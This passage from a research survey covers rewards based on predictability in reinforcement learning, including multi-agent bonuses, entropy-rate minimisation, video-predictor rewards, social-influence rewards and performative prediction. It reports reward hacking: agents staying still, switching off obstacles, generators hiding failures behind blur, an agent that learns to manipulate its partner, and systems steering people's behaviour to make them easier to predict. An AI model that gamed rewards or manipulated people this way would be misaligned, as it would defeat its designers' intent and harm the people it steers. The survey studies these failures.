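TeamReg hides the agent's action from the teammate that predicts it. If going to the goal is coded as +1 and walking away as −1, and the agent goes to the goal 95% of the time, the teammate's best prediction is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Its squared error is then 0.01 when the agent goes to the goal and 3.61 when it walks away.

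Hiding the action from the forward model would also fix ELIGN in this example. Given only the current observation, the model has to average over what the agent might do, so it predicts 0.90 as the next position. The error is then 0.1 or 0.3 (0.2 on average) if the agent goes to the goal, and 1.9 if it walks away.

| Reward for each action | Goes to the goal (expected) | Walks away (unexpected) |
|---|---|---|
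| ELIGN, model sees the action | −0.2 | 0 |
| ELIGN, action hidden from the model | −0.2 | −1.9 |
| TeamReg, as a penalty | −0.01 | −3.61 |

This is a misspecification, since the forward model in the example is as good as a forward model can be. Using an agent's own model in place of its neighbours' doesn't cause the problem, because the ideal reward also gives the neighbours' models the action. The substitution may even help in a mixed team. Suppose a slow agent's model has learned that one step covers 0.5 units, and a fast neighbour covers 1.0. The ideal reward would penalise the fast agent by 0.5 for every step and not at all for standing still. If the fast agent's own model replaces the slow agent's, the penalty disappears.

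If the floor in the example were dry everywhere, both actions would earn 0 and the reward would have no effect. The reward did have an effect in the experiments, so some error must have remained. Part of it probably arose because the forward models were still learning. At that stage, a model predicts the results of an agent's usual actions better than those of unusual ones, so the reward favours habitual behaviour. But Ma and colleagues report that the models' errors fell quickly within the first 5 to 10 rounds of training, and training went on for far longer.

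The other likely source is the rest of the group. An agent's observation includes the positions and velocities of others, which its own action does not determine, so it can earn more reward by staying where its neighbours move steadily, avoiding crowds, or keeping others out of sight. This is closer to the surprise avoidance of SMiRL than to meeting other agents' expectations. Avoiding crowds could by itself make agents spread out over separate goals, so the spreading does not show that they had learned to do what their neighbours expected.

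The reversed reward has the same ambiguity. It is a curiosity bonus computed on whatever the agent's opponents can also see, so an agent can earn it by being unpredictable or by seeking out places where the opponents themselves move erratically. Hiding the action from the model would be the simplest way to find out how much expectations contributed, but none of the versions that Ma and colleagues tested does this.

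### Making one agent predictable to an observer

Predictability also matters when only one agent is learning and someone else is watching, such as a person working next to a robot. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, point out that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent no reason to be predictable, and that many algorithms reward random actions to encourage exploration. They measure unpredictability by the entropy of the next state, given the current one:

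l(s) = −Σ P(s′ | s) log P(s′ | s)

Here P(s′ | s) covers both the randomness of the environment and the agent's own choice of action. The average of l over a very long run is the entropy rate h. The agent is trained to maximise its return minus k·h, where k sets the weight of predictability. Unlike SMiRL's reward, this objective does not penalise an agent for visiting many different states, as long as it does so in a predictable order.

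The quantity l depends on the whole policy, whereas standard algorithms need a reward that depends only on the state and the action. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore use a substitute that takes the action as given:

u(s, a) = −Σ P(s′ | s, a) log P(s′ | s, a)

This substitute has the same gap as ELIGN's reward. If an agent flips a coin to choose between two doors, and each door always leads to its own room, the entropy for an observer is 0.69 nats, but the substitute is 0.

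A theorem in the paper shows when the gap is harmless. The average of the substitute, call it h_u, is never larger than the true entropy rate. The two are equal for a deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state, because the action then adds no uncertainty. There is also always a deterministic policy that makes h_u as small as possible. Call it D. For any other policy π,

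h(D) = h_u(D) ≤ h_u(π) ≤ h(π)

so D is also the most predictable policy by the true measure. The theorem does not cover the agent with the coin. It minimises the substitute too, but its policy is random, so it can remain unpredictable. A designer who relies on the theorem has to make sure that the final policy is deterministic.

On the slippery floor, this measure also favours walking away, since always going to the goal has an entropy of 0.69 and always walking away has 0. This result fits the method's aim, because someone who watches the agent long enough will learn that it always walks away. The method makes an agent predictable to an observer who has learned its policy, but the agent might not do what a newcomer would expect.

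The agent has to learn the transition probabilities, so its estimate of the entropy may be wrong. Jarne Ornia and colleagues bound the damage for an environment with n states. Suppose that, for every state and action, the absolute differences between the learned and the true probabilities add up to at most ε. The error in the estimated h_u is then at most

K = ε log n − ε log ε

With 100 states, the largest possible entropy is 4.6, and K is 0.09 when ε = 0.01 and 0.69 when ε = 0.1. The policy that looks best under the learned model can be worse than the true best policy by at most 2K, because the model can overrate the first by up to K and underrate the second by up to K. This limits how much a policy can gain by exploiting the model's mistakes.

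The condition is hard to meet because the model must be nearly right for every state and action, including those the agent has hardly ever tried, and the agent's own experience cannot ensure that. The bound also grows with the number of states, and it does not apply directly to continuous states, which most of the experiments used. In those experiments, the agent estimated entropy from the squared error of a forward model, so in practice it was rewarded for avoiding prediction error as well as for doing the task.

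In those experiments, agents on a simulated motorway with a predictability weight of k = 0.1 slowed down and stopped overtaking. They received less reward per moment because the task rewards speed, but their episodes lasted longer, and their total reward rose from 18.9 to 21.1. For a simulated four-legged robot, a weight of 0.05 left the reward almost unchanged, while a weight of 0.5 cut it by about half, from 2,459 to 1,204. Jarne Ornia and colleagues do not claim that lower entropy is desirable in every application.

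In two other tasks, the agents made things predictable in ways a designer might not have intended. One was a grid with moving obstacles and a switch that stopped them but slightly reduced the agents' reward. Agents trained without the entropy term tried to dodge the obstacles, while agents trained with it consistently went to the switch first. Stopping the obstacles is sensible when they serve no purpose, but the entropy term would equally reward switching off another robot that was doing useful work.

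The other was a roundabout shared with other cars. Most of the unpredictability there came from the traffic, so the agents learned to drive through at a constant high speed to get out as fast as possible. The most predictable agents earned less reward than those trained without the entropy term, and their episodes ended sooner, which suggests more collisions. Their steady speed made them easy to predict in that respect, but they lowered the entropy partly by spending less time near other drivers.

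## Predictors trained on videos of good behaviour, since 2023

A predictor that learns from video alone has no record of actions, whereas ELIGN's forward model receives the agent's action. The video predictor must forecast both what the person or robot on screen will do next and what will happen as a result, so its errors reflect both. If the videos show only skilled behaviour, it gives a high probability to the frames that skilled behaviour usually produces.

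Designers can use a video predictor to specify a task. They train it on recordings of experts, freeze it, and reward an agent for producing frames that the predictor assigns high probability. The frozen predictor serves as a fixed description of good behaviour, whereas in the curiosity research, prediction errors showed what the predictor had yet to learn.

### From expert videos to a reward

Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, call their version VIPER, short for video prediction rewards. They first collected videos of experts. For 15 simulated control tasks and 7 Atari games, they trained agents on the true task reward and kept the best 50 or 100 of 1,000 episodes per task. For six tasks with a simulated robot arm, a motion-planning program with full knowledge of the scene supplied 100 demonstrations per task.

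An encoder then turned each frame into a grid of 64 or 256 codes, each standing for a small patch of the image. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, learned to predict these codes one at a time from the preceding codes and the last few frames. Escontrela and colleagues trained one such model for each of the three groups of tasks, usually with a label to indicate the task. They then froze it and trained new agents on the reward

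r = log p(next frame | last k frames) + β · exploration bonus

The log-probability of a frame is the sum of the log-probabilities of its codes. The constant β weights the bonus, which is either random network distillation or disagreement between several models.

The agents trained with VIPER worked from images and never received the task reward. On the control tasks, they did nearly as well as agents that were trained on the true reward and also had exact positions and speeds. They came close on Atari too. On the robot-arm tasks, they did better than agents trained on the true reward. That reward arrives only after a long sequence of correct actions, whereas VIPER gives a reward at every frame. VIPER also beat an adversarial method, in which a second network learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the experts'.

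The reward could also extend to combinations of robot arm and task that were missing from the videos. Escontrela and colleagues trained one predictor on videos of one type of arm doing 23 tasks and another type doing 30, with 20 tasks in common. The videos never showed the second arm doing the saucepan task, but the predictor's reward was good enough to train a policy for that arm on that task.

Most of the experts in these videos had learned from a task reward, so the experiments don't show that designers can do without one altogether. Escontrela and colleagues acknowledge that expert recordings from the agent's own environment are not readily available in the real world.

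### Likely sequences and typical ones

Even if a predictor modelled the experts perfectly, log p would not be the right reward. Escontrela and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. If it is tossed 1,000 times, the most probable single sequence is 1,000 heads, with a log-probability of 1,000 · log 0.6 = −511. A particular sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails has a log-probability of −673, so it is about 10⁷⁰ times less probable. But a vast number of sequences have roughly 600 heads and only one has 1,000, so in practice a person tossing the coin will always see roughly 600 heads.

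Suppose that the experts' behaviour varies like this coin, and that an agent can choose the face. Always choosing heads gives the agent a reward of −0.51 per toss, while copying the experts by choosing heads 60% of the time gives an average of −0.67. The reward therefore favours a sequence that no expert would produce. Because the predictor is correct, this is a misspecification of the reward.

The remedy is to reward the agent for matching the experts' whole distribution. Let q(x) be the probability that the agent produces video x, and p(x) the probability that the predictor assigns to it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

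KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)] = −Σ q(x) log p(x) − H(q)

where H(q) = −Σ q(x) log q(x) is the entropy of the agent's videos. Making the divergence as small as possible therefore means maximising

average of log p(x) + H(q)

The first term is VIPER's reward summed over the video, since a video's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its frames, each given the frames before it. The second term, which is new, rewards variety. In the coin example, always choosing heads scores −0.51 + 0 = −0.51, while copying the experts scores −0.67 + 0.67 = 0. No other policy reaches 0, because the divergence is zero only when the two distributions match.

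The entropy of an agent's future frames is hard to compute, so VIPER uses the exploration bonus in its place. On the control tasks, the agent's behaviour collapsed without the bonus and improved as the bonus's weight increased. But the bonus is only a rough substitute. Entropy would keep rewarding a mixture of heads and tails, whereas once an agent has seen both faces of the coin many times, neither random network distillation nor disagreement gives it any reward for tails, so always choosing heads becomes the better policy again.

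### Robot arms that hardly moved

On the robot-arm tasks, VIPER at first produced policies that rarely moved or touched anything, because the predictor gave a high probability to videos of a motionless arm. Escontrela and colleagues suspect that the recordings contributed to this. The robot's controls ran at a high frequency and the arm accelerated slowly at the start of each demonstration, so neighbouring frames were almost identical.

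An accurate predictor can have this effect too. Suppose the arm looks still for the first eight frames of every demonstration and then moves, and the predictor receives only the last four frames. Each demonstration contains five runs of four still frames, starting at frames 1 to 5. Four of these runs are followed by another still frame, so the correct probability of another still frame is 0.8. An arm that never moves earns −0.22 per frame throughout the episode, and moving earns less whenever the predictor gives the arm's next position a probability below 0.8.

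Escontrela and colleagues solved the problem by using only every fourth frame, both to train the predictor and to compute the reward. In the example, the predictor would then receive frames 1, 5, 9 and so on. The arm is still in frames 1 and 5 but always moving by frame 9, so the sampled demonstrations never contain three still frames in a row. A well-trained predictor would give a third still frame a very low probability, so the agent would have to move.

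This failure is mainly a misspecification. More demonstrations of the same kind would leave the probability at 0.8, so the designers had to change the prediction task. A longer memory might also have helped, but no demonstration shows an arm that has been still for 80 frames, so the predictor's output in that case would be unreliable.

Other versions of the reward had the same weakness. A predictor given no earlier frames can only estimate how common each frame is, and Escontrela and colleagues expect an agent trained on that estimate to stand still in many tasks. They also trained agents on the curiosity bonus from BYOL-Explore with its sign reversed, and these agents often settled into a fixed pose, which was easy to predict.

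### An unfamiliar score in Pong

The expert in the Pong videos never conceded a point, so the opponent's score was always zero. Escontrela and colleagues saw agents that were still learning behave more erratically as soon as the opponent scored, because the predictor had not been trained on nonzero opponent scores and its reward became noisy.

A few digits can have a large effect because the reward is the sum of the log-probabilities of all 256 codes in an Atari frame. If every code has a probability of 0.99, the reward is −2.6. If an unfamiliar digit reduces the probability of four codes to 0.01, the reward falls to −21, however well the agent is playing.

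This is a blind spot caused by missing training data. The agent gained nothing from it, so it isn't exploitation. Escontrela and colleagues masked the scoreboard when they trained the predictor, and the resulting policies were generally more stable. The mask is a deliberate blind spot, but it is harmless because the score has no bearing on how to play the next ball. They also found a harmful blind spot in Breakout, where a coarse grid of codes could leave out the ball. When it did, the predictor could not directly reward the agent for hitting the ball.

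### Rewarding certainty instead of likelihood

Later in 2023, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Reward*, reported another problem with VIPER. Its reward dropped sharply on expert videos that were not in the training data, even though the behaviour in them was just as good. They replaced VIPER's predictor with a video diffusion model, which generates frames by gradually removing noise, and they also changed the reward:

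r = average of log p(z | recent frames), over frames z drawn from the predictor itself

Diffusion Reward uses the negative entropy of the prediction as its reward, so the reward is higher when the predicted next frames vary less, whereas VIPER scores the frame that actually came next. Predictions are expected to vary less after familiar expert behaviour. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the frames generated after random behaviour differed from one another about three and a half times as much as those generated after expert behaviour.

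A predictor can also be certain simply because a scene is easy to predict. A perfect predictor of the joiner from the first section would be more certain while the glue dries than during sawing, so this reward also favours waiting. On nearly all tasks, Huang and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.05 against 0.95 for random network distillation, and added the task's own reward for success. They call the task reward crucial, because an agent with no feedback from the environment can fail to make progress on complex tasks. On ten robot tasks, split into two groups, the combination beat the best alternative by 38% in one group and 35% in the other.

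Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TeViR*, tested VIPER and Diffusion Reward without the task reward. Both failed on most of the eight simulated robot tasks within two million training steps. The agent trained with Diffusion Reward learned to close a door, then lost the ability. Chen and colleagues argue that such rewards reduce uncertainty but give little guidance towards a distant goal. These results come from developers of a competing method, with three training runs each, but they fit what Huang and colleagues had said about the task reward. In another comparison, in *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an agent trained with Diffusion Reward picked up a puck and carried it away from the target.

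### Rewarding progress towards a goal

In TeViR, a video model receives the first camera image and a written instruction, such as "close a door", and generates eight frames that show how the task should go. TeViR then rewards the agent for matching these frames, with larger rewards for later ones. To stop the agent from skipping steps, such as pulling a door without grasping the handle, TeViR tracks the furthest frame the agent has matched and unlocks later frames one at a time.

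This safeguard is incomplete because the agent also gets a bonus of 1 whenever the camera image closely resembles the final frame, even if it hasn't matched the earlier ones, while the order-dependent part of the progress reward stays below 1. The method also depends on a good plan. When Chen and colleagues replaced 12.5% of the generated frames with irrelevant or misplaced ones, the success rate at closing a window fell from 97% to 57%. When they replaced 25%, it fell to 33%.

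Wang and colleagues compare the agent's behaviour with a generated goal video in a similar way, but add the result to the task's own detailed reward. This raised the average return from 398 to 822 in a task where the robot moves an object from one bin to another. *SRPO* (2025) measures a robot's progress on a task directly from the internal representations of a pretrained world model, and *ViVa* (2026) uses a pretrained video generator to estimate the value of the robot's situation.

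Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, stay closer to VIPER but predict only the motion of objects. Their predictor learns from videos that people filmed from their own viewpoint while doing household tasks. For each point on a relevant object, such as a microwave door, it predicts where the point will move next. The reward compares this with the motion that the robot causes:

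r = sum over points of max(cos(predicted motion, observed motion), 0)

The cosine is 1 if the two motions have the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The formula ignores the robot's arm, so it does not matter that the arm looks nothing like a human hand. The robot also cannot earn reward by imitating a person's movements without moving the object. A still object has no observed motion to match, so the formula removes the incentive that kept VIPER's robot arms motionless.

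A different weakness of the formula is that it doesn't penalise moving the door the wrong way, since the lowest possible reward for a point is 0. A robot could in principle collect reward repeatedly by opening the door a little and closing it again. Verghese and Atkeson start with a policy copied from ten demonstrations on the robot and use reinforcement learning only to correct it, which probably makes such behaviour less likely. An hour of practice on a real robot raised the success rate on a task by more than 30%.

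### Choosing between generated videos

Researchers have also used learned predictors to judge videos made by other AI models. Generated videos often break the laws of physics, for example by showing solid objects passing through each other. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores each video by how well V-JEPA 2 predicts the video's later frames from its earlier ones. V-JEPA 2 was trained on a large collection of internet videos and predicts learned features instead of pixels. The reward, called WMReward, is the similarity between the predicted and actual features.

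The simplest use is to generate several videos and keep the one with the highest reward. On a test of how well generators continue real videos of physical events, choosing from 16 candidates raised the generator MAGI-1's score from 55.2 to 60.3. Also using the reward to steer generation raised it to 62.0.

When the generator worked from a written description, choosing from eight candidates raised the share of videos that an AI evaluator judged physically consistent from 25.0% to 32.8%. But the share that followed the description fell from 54.4% to 45.3%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this is because V-JEPA 2 never receives the description. Human judges saw little or no decline in how well the videos followed it. V-JEPA 2 also captures some aspects of physics, such as weight and friction, only to a limited extent.

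The preference for stillness returned here as well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPAR*, describe a test in which the prompt asked for a porcelain statue on a rotating base, and WMReward chose a video in which the statue barely moved. They also argue that a low prediction error may only mean that a scene is easy to predict. For a cup under a load, tearing paper and mixing paints, WMReward preferred the less plausible of two videos. Their remedy is to take the first and middle frames of each video, repeat each one to make a frozen clip, and compare the errors:

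r = average error on the frozen clips − average error on the video

The subtraction resembles attempts to remove noise from curiosity rewards, since it uses a second estimate to account for how hard each scene is to predict. The full method also gives more weight to small regions with large errors and makes two adjustments for changes over time. Zhang and colleagues tested it by using it to choose among three candidates from the same generator.

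| How the video was chosen | Physics-IQ Verified | PhyGenBench | VideoPhy-2 Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 40.6 | 62.1 | 59.8 |
| WMReward | 42.9 | 61.9 | 61.1 |
| Subtraction only | 43.5 | 64.2 | 60.6 |
| Full SPAR | 44.5 | 65.0 | 62.8 |
| Full SPAR without the frozen clips | 43.9 | 62.1 | 61.1 |

The frozen clips help on all three tests, though subtraction alone does slightly worse than WMReward on the last. A completely still video would get a reward of 0, because it is identical to its own frozen clips. A moving video gets a higher reward only if the predictor makes smaller errors on the motion than on the frozen frames.

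Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, found that repeating a single frame usually raised V-JEPA 2's error on videos of colliding and falling objects, so stillness does not always lower the error. However, they used a smaller version of the model than Zhang and colleagues and computed the error differently, and a statue that barely moves is not the same as a frozen image.

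Hristov and colleagues also found a more serious error. They made videos of a ball above either a solid platform or a hole. In some the ball stopped at the height of the platform, and in others it kept falling. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, even with a platform there to stop it. A reward based on this error would therefore tend to be higher when the ball falls through a solid platform. A generator trained on such a reward could exploit the mistake, although Hristov and colleagues did not train anything on the error.

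### Limiting exploitation in video training

The clearest reports of exploitation in this area involve models that score finished videos instead of predicting frames. In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained generators of robot videos on two such models, but the rewards and the videos hardly improved. Among the videos with misleadingly high scores were some that hid mistakes behind blur or obstructions, barely moved, simplified the background, or broke the laws of physics. *Wan-R1* (2026) also reports reward hacking when a vision-language model judged a generator's videos of routes through mazes. The researchers replaced the judge with rules that compare each route with the correct one.

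Few robot tasks have a correct answer that a program can check so easily. Li and colleagues instead use a multimodal AI model that first describes what happens in the video without knowing the instruction, so that it is less likely to report what was supposed to happen. It then checks the description against a fixed list of the task's requirements. WMReward's prediction error can prompt it to look at the video again, but does not enter the reward directly. The reward is

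r = (0.7T + 0.2P + 0.1V) · (0.5 + 0.5P)

where T, P and V are scores of up to 1 for completing the task, physical plausibility and visual quality. A clear, plausible video of a robot doing nothing would earn 0.3 by this formula. Li and colleagues therefore set the reward to 0 whenever the task has failed or the video hides the evidence. In their tests, the system gave fewer undeserved rewards to failed or obscured attempts, but they had developed it partly on the same 180 videos, so it may do less well on new ones.

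## Whether mutual predictability brings cooperation

ELIGN's agents had a task, and the bonus for predictability only adjusted how they did it. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) of Google DeepMind removed the task. They wanted to know which rewards would make two agents seek each other out, and whether such a reward could then lead one agent to help the other without being rewarded for helping. The behavior of infants motivated their work. Infants try to copy an adult's tongue movements within an hour of birth, and they become distressed when a parent's face suddenly goes still. Fernando and colleagues suggest that people are born with a drive to understand others and to be understood by them.

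### Two agents on a circle

The set-up comes from a psychology experiment. Two people each use a mouse to steer a marker around a circle, and feel a buzz when their marker meets the other person's marker, a fixed object, or the other person's "shadow", which follows that person's marker at a constant distance. Both people feel the buzz when their markers meet, but only one feels it when their marker meets the other's shadow. Pairs usually find each other, often by taking turns to move, and then spend most of their time interacting.

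In the simulated version, positions on the circle run from 0 to 1. At each of the 100 steps in an episode, an agent moves 0.05 to the left or right, or stays still. Each agent's shadow is 0.2 away from it. Each agent receives four numbers: its position, whether it felt a crossing on the previous step, its last action and its last reward. None of these numbers identifies what the agent has met. Earlier simulations had rewarded agents directly for being close to each other, which requires someone outside the agent to know where the other agent is. Fernando and colleagues wanted a reward that each agent could compute from its own experience.

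Each agent also has a predictor, a small recurrent network that forecasts whether a crossing will occur at the next step, with confidence p. The predictor keeps training on the agent's records after every episode.

### Why curiosity did not bring the agents together

To model the drive to understand, Fernando and colleagues used a form of curiosity:

r = 1 − p if the prediction was right

r = pⁿ if the prediction was wrong

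The reward for a correct prediction is largest when the predictor's confidence was low, and the reward for a wrong one is largest when its confidence was high. The 1991 error reward is given for mistakes of every kind, while this one is largest for mistakes in situations the predictor seemed to have mastered. Another agent seems like a good source of such mistakes, since it can behave regularly for a while and then do something new.

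Over five training runs, the curious agents showed no overall preference for each other. In a typical run, a strong preference appeared around iteration 200 of about 2,000 and soon disappeared. The agents settled into repeatedly crossing something, whether or not it was the other agent, and moving away between crossings. Most of their reward came at first from the predictor's correct predictions, and later from its confident but wrong ones.

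Fernando and colleagues attribute this to the predictor's limits. Because every predictor has limits, a policy can always produce surprises without a partner by acting at the edge of what the predictor has learned. The policy then gets its reward by exploiting the predictor's weaknesses, not through the social contact the designers hoped for.

A better predictor would not have been enough, however. Suppose the confidence is accurate, so that predictions made with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time. The average reward is then

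p(1 − p) + (1 − p)pⁿ

With n = 2, the average reward peaks at about 0.38 when p is 0.58 and falls to 0.09 when p is 0.95. Even with a perfect predictor, the reward is highest for events that are close to a coin toss, which is the noisy-television problem again. An overconfident predictor gives an even higher reward. If it reports 0.95 but is right only half the time, the average is 0.48.

The agent may also have been creating surprise through its own choices. As Fernando and colleagues describe it, the predictor receives the agent's last action but not its next one. An agent next to the fixed object could therefore surprise its own predictor by stepping onto the object only some of the time, which would fit the repeated crossings. The researchers report no test with a larger predictor or one that knows the next action, so it is hard to tell how much of the result came from the predictor's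 limits. In their sample episodes, reward did build up faster when an agent was interacting with its partner or the partner's shadow. The partner seems to have been somewhat more surprising than the fixed object, but not by enough to create a lasting preference.

### Rewards for imitation and influence

To model the drive to be understood, Fernando and colleagues began with imitation. The simplest reward for imitation penalizes the difference between the two agents' actions, and an earlier study had used this penalty alongside a task reward. Without a task, the agents can maximize the reward by never moving, because the difference is then zero. Any pair rewarded only for predicting each other accurately can do the same, because a partner that never moves is the easiest to predict.

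Fernando and colleagues avoided it by rewarding only patterns that involve movement. They compare the first five of an agent's last ten steps with the second five, and look at when crossings begin and end. An agent earns the reward for imitating if it feels a pattern of crossings while standing still and then moves so as to reproduce it. It earns the reward for promoting imitation if it produces a pattern by moving and then feels the same pattern while standing still. Each reward is proportional to

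number of matching patterns / number of opportunities to match

An agent that stands still beside the fixed object senses no change, so it gets no reward from the object. It can get a little reward from a shadow, because the shadow moves when the agent it belongs to moves.

With these rewards, the agents crossed each other far more often than they crossed anything else. Their interactions were very stereotyped, with long runs of the same crossing and uncrossing.

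The next reward drops the requirement of an exact copy and uses mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If X is what one agent does and Y is what the other does next,

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y) is the entropy of Y, and H(Y | X) is the entropy that remains for someone who knows X. The mutual information is therefore the average surprise about the second agent that knowledge of the first removes. It can't be larger than H(Y), so an agent that always does the same thing gives a value of zero.

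A simplified example shows the difference this makes. On each turn, a leader chooses whether to cross (1) or not (0), and a follower then faces the same choice. The table shows the prediction error of an ideal predictor that is given the leader's choice and predicts the follower's.

| Behaviour of the pair | Minus squared difference | Minus squared prediction error | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
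| Neither ever crosses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leader tosses a coin, follower copies | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Leader tosses a coin, follower does the opposite | −1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both toss separate coins | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |

Only mutual information distinguishes a pair of agents that interact from a pair that do nothing. It also rewards a follower that always does the opposite of the leader as much as one that copies the leader.

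In the experiment, each agent keeps a record of its last 20 exchanges, each four steps long. It computes the mutual information between the crossings it felt while still and those it then caused by moving, once for all 20 exchanges and once for only the first 15. The difference is its reward for being influenced, which Fernando and colleagues call impressionability. The reward for influence is the same calculation for crossings that it caused and those it felt afterwards:

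r = [I₂₀(felt, then caused) − I₁₅(felt, then caused)] + [I₂₀(caused, then felt) − I₁₅(caused, then felt)]

The subtraction means that an agent earns reward for a recent strengthening of the link between the two.

These agents also strongly preferred each other, and their interactions were less stereotyped than with the imitation rewards. By iteration 1,500, the agents were meeting less often but their rewards were still rising, because systematic exchanges earn more than random ones. When Fernando and colleagues removed the reward for being influenced, the agents met just as often and took turns influencing each other. An agent has to be close to its partner to influence it, which also lets the partner influence it back.

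Another test added a two-step delay between observing and acting, so the agents could stay in sync only by anticipating each other. They still preferred each other, and learned to travel around the circle together, occasionally stopping and catching up. They earned less reward than without the delay but crossed each other more often.

The rewards worked without anyone telling the agents which crossings came from the partner, but the designers built a good deal of knowledge into the formulas. The formulas assume that an agent caused a crossing if the agent moved, and that someone else caused it if the agent stood still. If two agents move side by side and the crossing signal stays on, each could infer that the other is there, but the formulas don't reward that inference.

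### A task that pays only one agent

In the test of cooperation, one agent, the sender, receives a signal of +1 or −1, chosen at random for each episode. When the signal is +1, the sender gets a reward of +1 for every step its partner spends in the top half of the circle and −1 for every step the partner spends in the bottom half. When the signal is −1, the rewards switch signs. The partner never receives the signal and gets no reward from the task, wherever it goes.

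With the task reward alone, the partner did not cooperate. When both agents were also rewarded for influencing and being influenced, the sender learned to guide its partner to the correct half of the circle. The sender cannot give its partner task reward, but the partner now earns reward from interaction, so the sender can use interaction to make one half more rewarding than the other.

When the agents had a task, removing the reward for being influenced and keeping only the reward for influence made it harder for the sender to steer its partner, and the two spent less time together. The same change had made no difference without the task. This makes sense if information has to flow from the sender to its partner, because the sender then has little to learn in return.

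A reward for mutual influence can produce help that the task itself doesn't reward, though this result comes from one very small world and is averaged over five runs. Because each pair trained together from the start, Fernando and colleagues expect the policies to work only with that one partner. They suggest pairing agents at random during training, but did not try this. They also did not use the task to compare social rewards, so rewarding imitation might have worked as well.

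The word "cooperation" also slightly overstates this result. The partner went where the sender led it because the designers had given it a reward that the sender could supply. The same reward could presumably have drawn the partner to the top half of the circle even if being there were bad for it, much as TeamReg produced agents that let their teammates drag them around. Fernando and colleagues write that the sender learned to "manipulate/guide" its partner.

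### Changing people to predict them

A system that predicts people can lower its error by learning more about them or by making them more predictable. Suppose someone chooses comedies 60% of the time and documentaries 40% of the time, at random. The best possible predictor gives comedies a probability of 0.6 and has an average squared error of 0.24, which more data about the person can't reduce. If the person comes to choose comedies 95% of the time, the lowest possible error falls to about 0.05.

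*Performative Power*, by Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), puts this in a formula. Let φ be the model that a firm uses now and θ a model that might replace it. Write R(φ, θ) for the error of θ on people as they behave under φ, and R(θ, θ) for its error on people as they behave once θ is in use. Then

R(θ, θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

Lowering the first term on the right is ordinary learning, while lowering the term in brackets is steering, which means moving people towards behaviour that the model predicts better. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes these as two ways to predict well, of which machine learning had studied only the first. As a predictor improves, it has less to gain from learning, so steering accounts for more of the improvement still possible. The incentive to steer is therefore a misspecification that better data about people cannot remove.

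How much a firm can gain this way depends on its power over people. Hardt and colleagues define that power, P, as the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause. If a one-unit change in the data changes the error by at most L, then a model's error on people before and after it affects them can differ by at most LP. A firm that only learns may have an error up to LP higher than on its current data, and a firm that steers may have one up to LP lower, so steering reduces error by at most 2LP. In a simple market model, Hardt and colleagues find that a monopoly has the most power, and that competition between two firms with interchangeable services can reduce their power to zero.

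Checking the predictor's accuracy would not reveal whether it steers the behavior it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that predictions can influence what people do and still be calibrated, meaning that events predicted with 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Calibration measures whether predictions match outcomes, regardless of what caused those outcomes.

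The best-known version of the argument concerns recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media and streaming services. In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes of an algorithm that maximises clicks, "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." The algorithm can then show people items they are likely to click on. Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and blames such algorithms for a resurgence of fascism.

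Rewarding clicks is different from rewarding predictability, though. Someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but brings the platform nothing. A system rewarded for accuracy could gain by boring its users, while a system rewarded for clicks has a reason to make them predictable only if they become reliably eager to click.

Both kinds of system also need a way to learn from delayed effects. If a recommender is trained only to predict the next click after each item, it isn't rewarded for changing a user's taste in a way that improves its score a month later. Some platforms do train for the longer term. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues mention work by YouTube and Meta that uses reinforcement learning for recommendations.

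### What simulated users show

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows the incentive in a very small prediction problem. They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. They note that it can be desirable, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crash it predicted.

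In one test, a system predicts two random numbers and is penalized by the sum of the squared errors. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction of each is 0. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second stops varying on the next step. If both have a variance of 1, a system that always predicts zero has an average total error of 2 per step. A system that always predicts just over 0.5 for the first number has an average total error of about 1.25, because this adds about 0.25 to the first number's error but removes the second number's variance entirely.

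Ordinary training passed the test, since it adjusts each prediction to fit the current numbers and ignores what happens next. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training without changing the measure of success. This method runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to make later numbers easier to predict had lower errors, so they were more likely to be copied. With large populations, the system often learned to distort one prediction to make the other easier.

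They found a similar result in a game where an agent can give up some reward now to earn more on the next step. The agent was trained only on immediate reward, so it should never have made the sacrifice, but with population-based training it often did. Q-learning, a standard method with no outer loop, also did so in three of five runs. In those runs, the agent's experience linked making the sacrifice with the benefits of having made it one step earlier. A designer therefore can't be sure that training an agent only on immediate reward will remove the incentive to pursue later reward.

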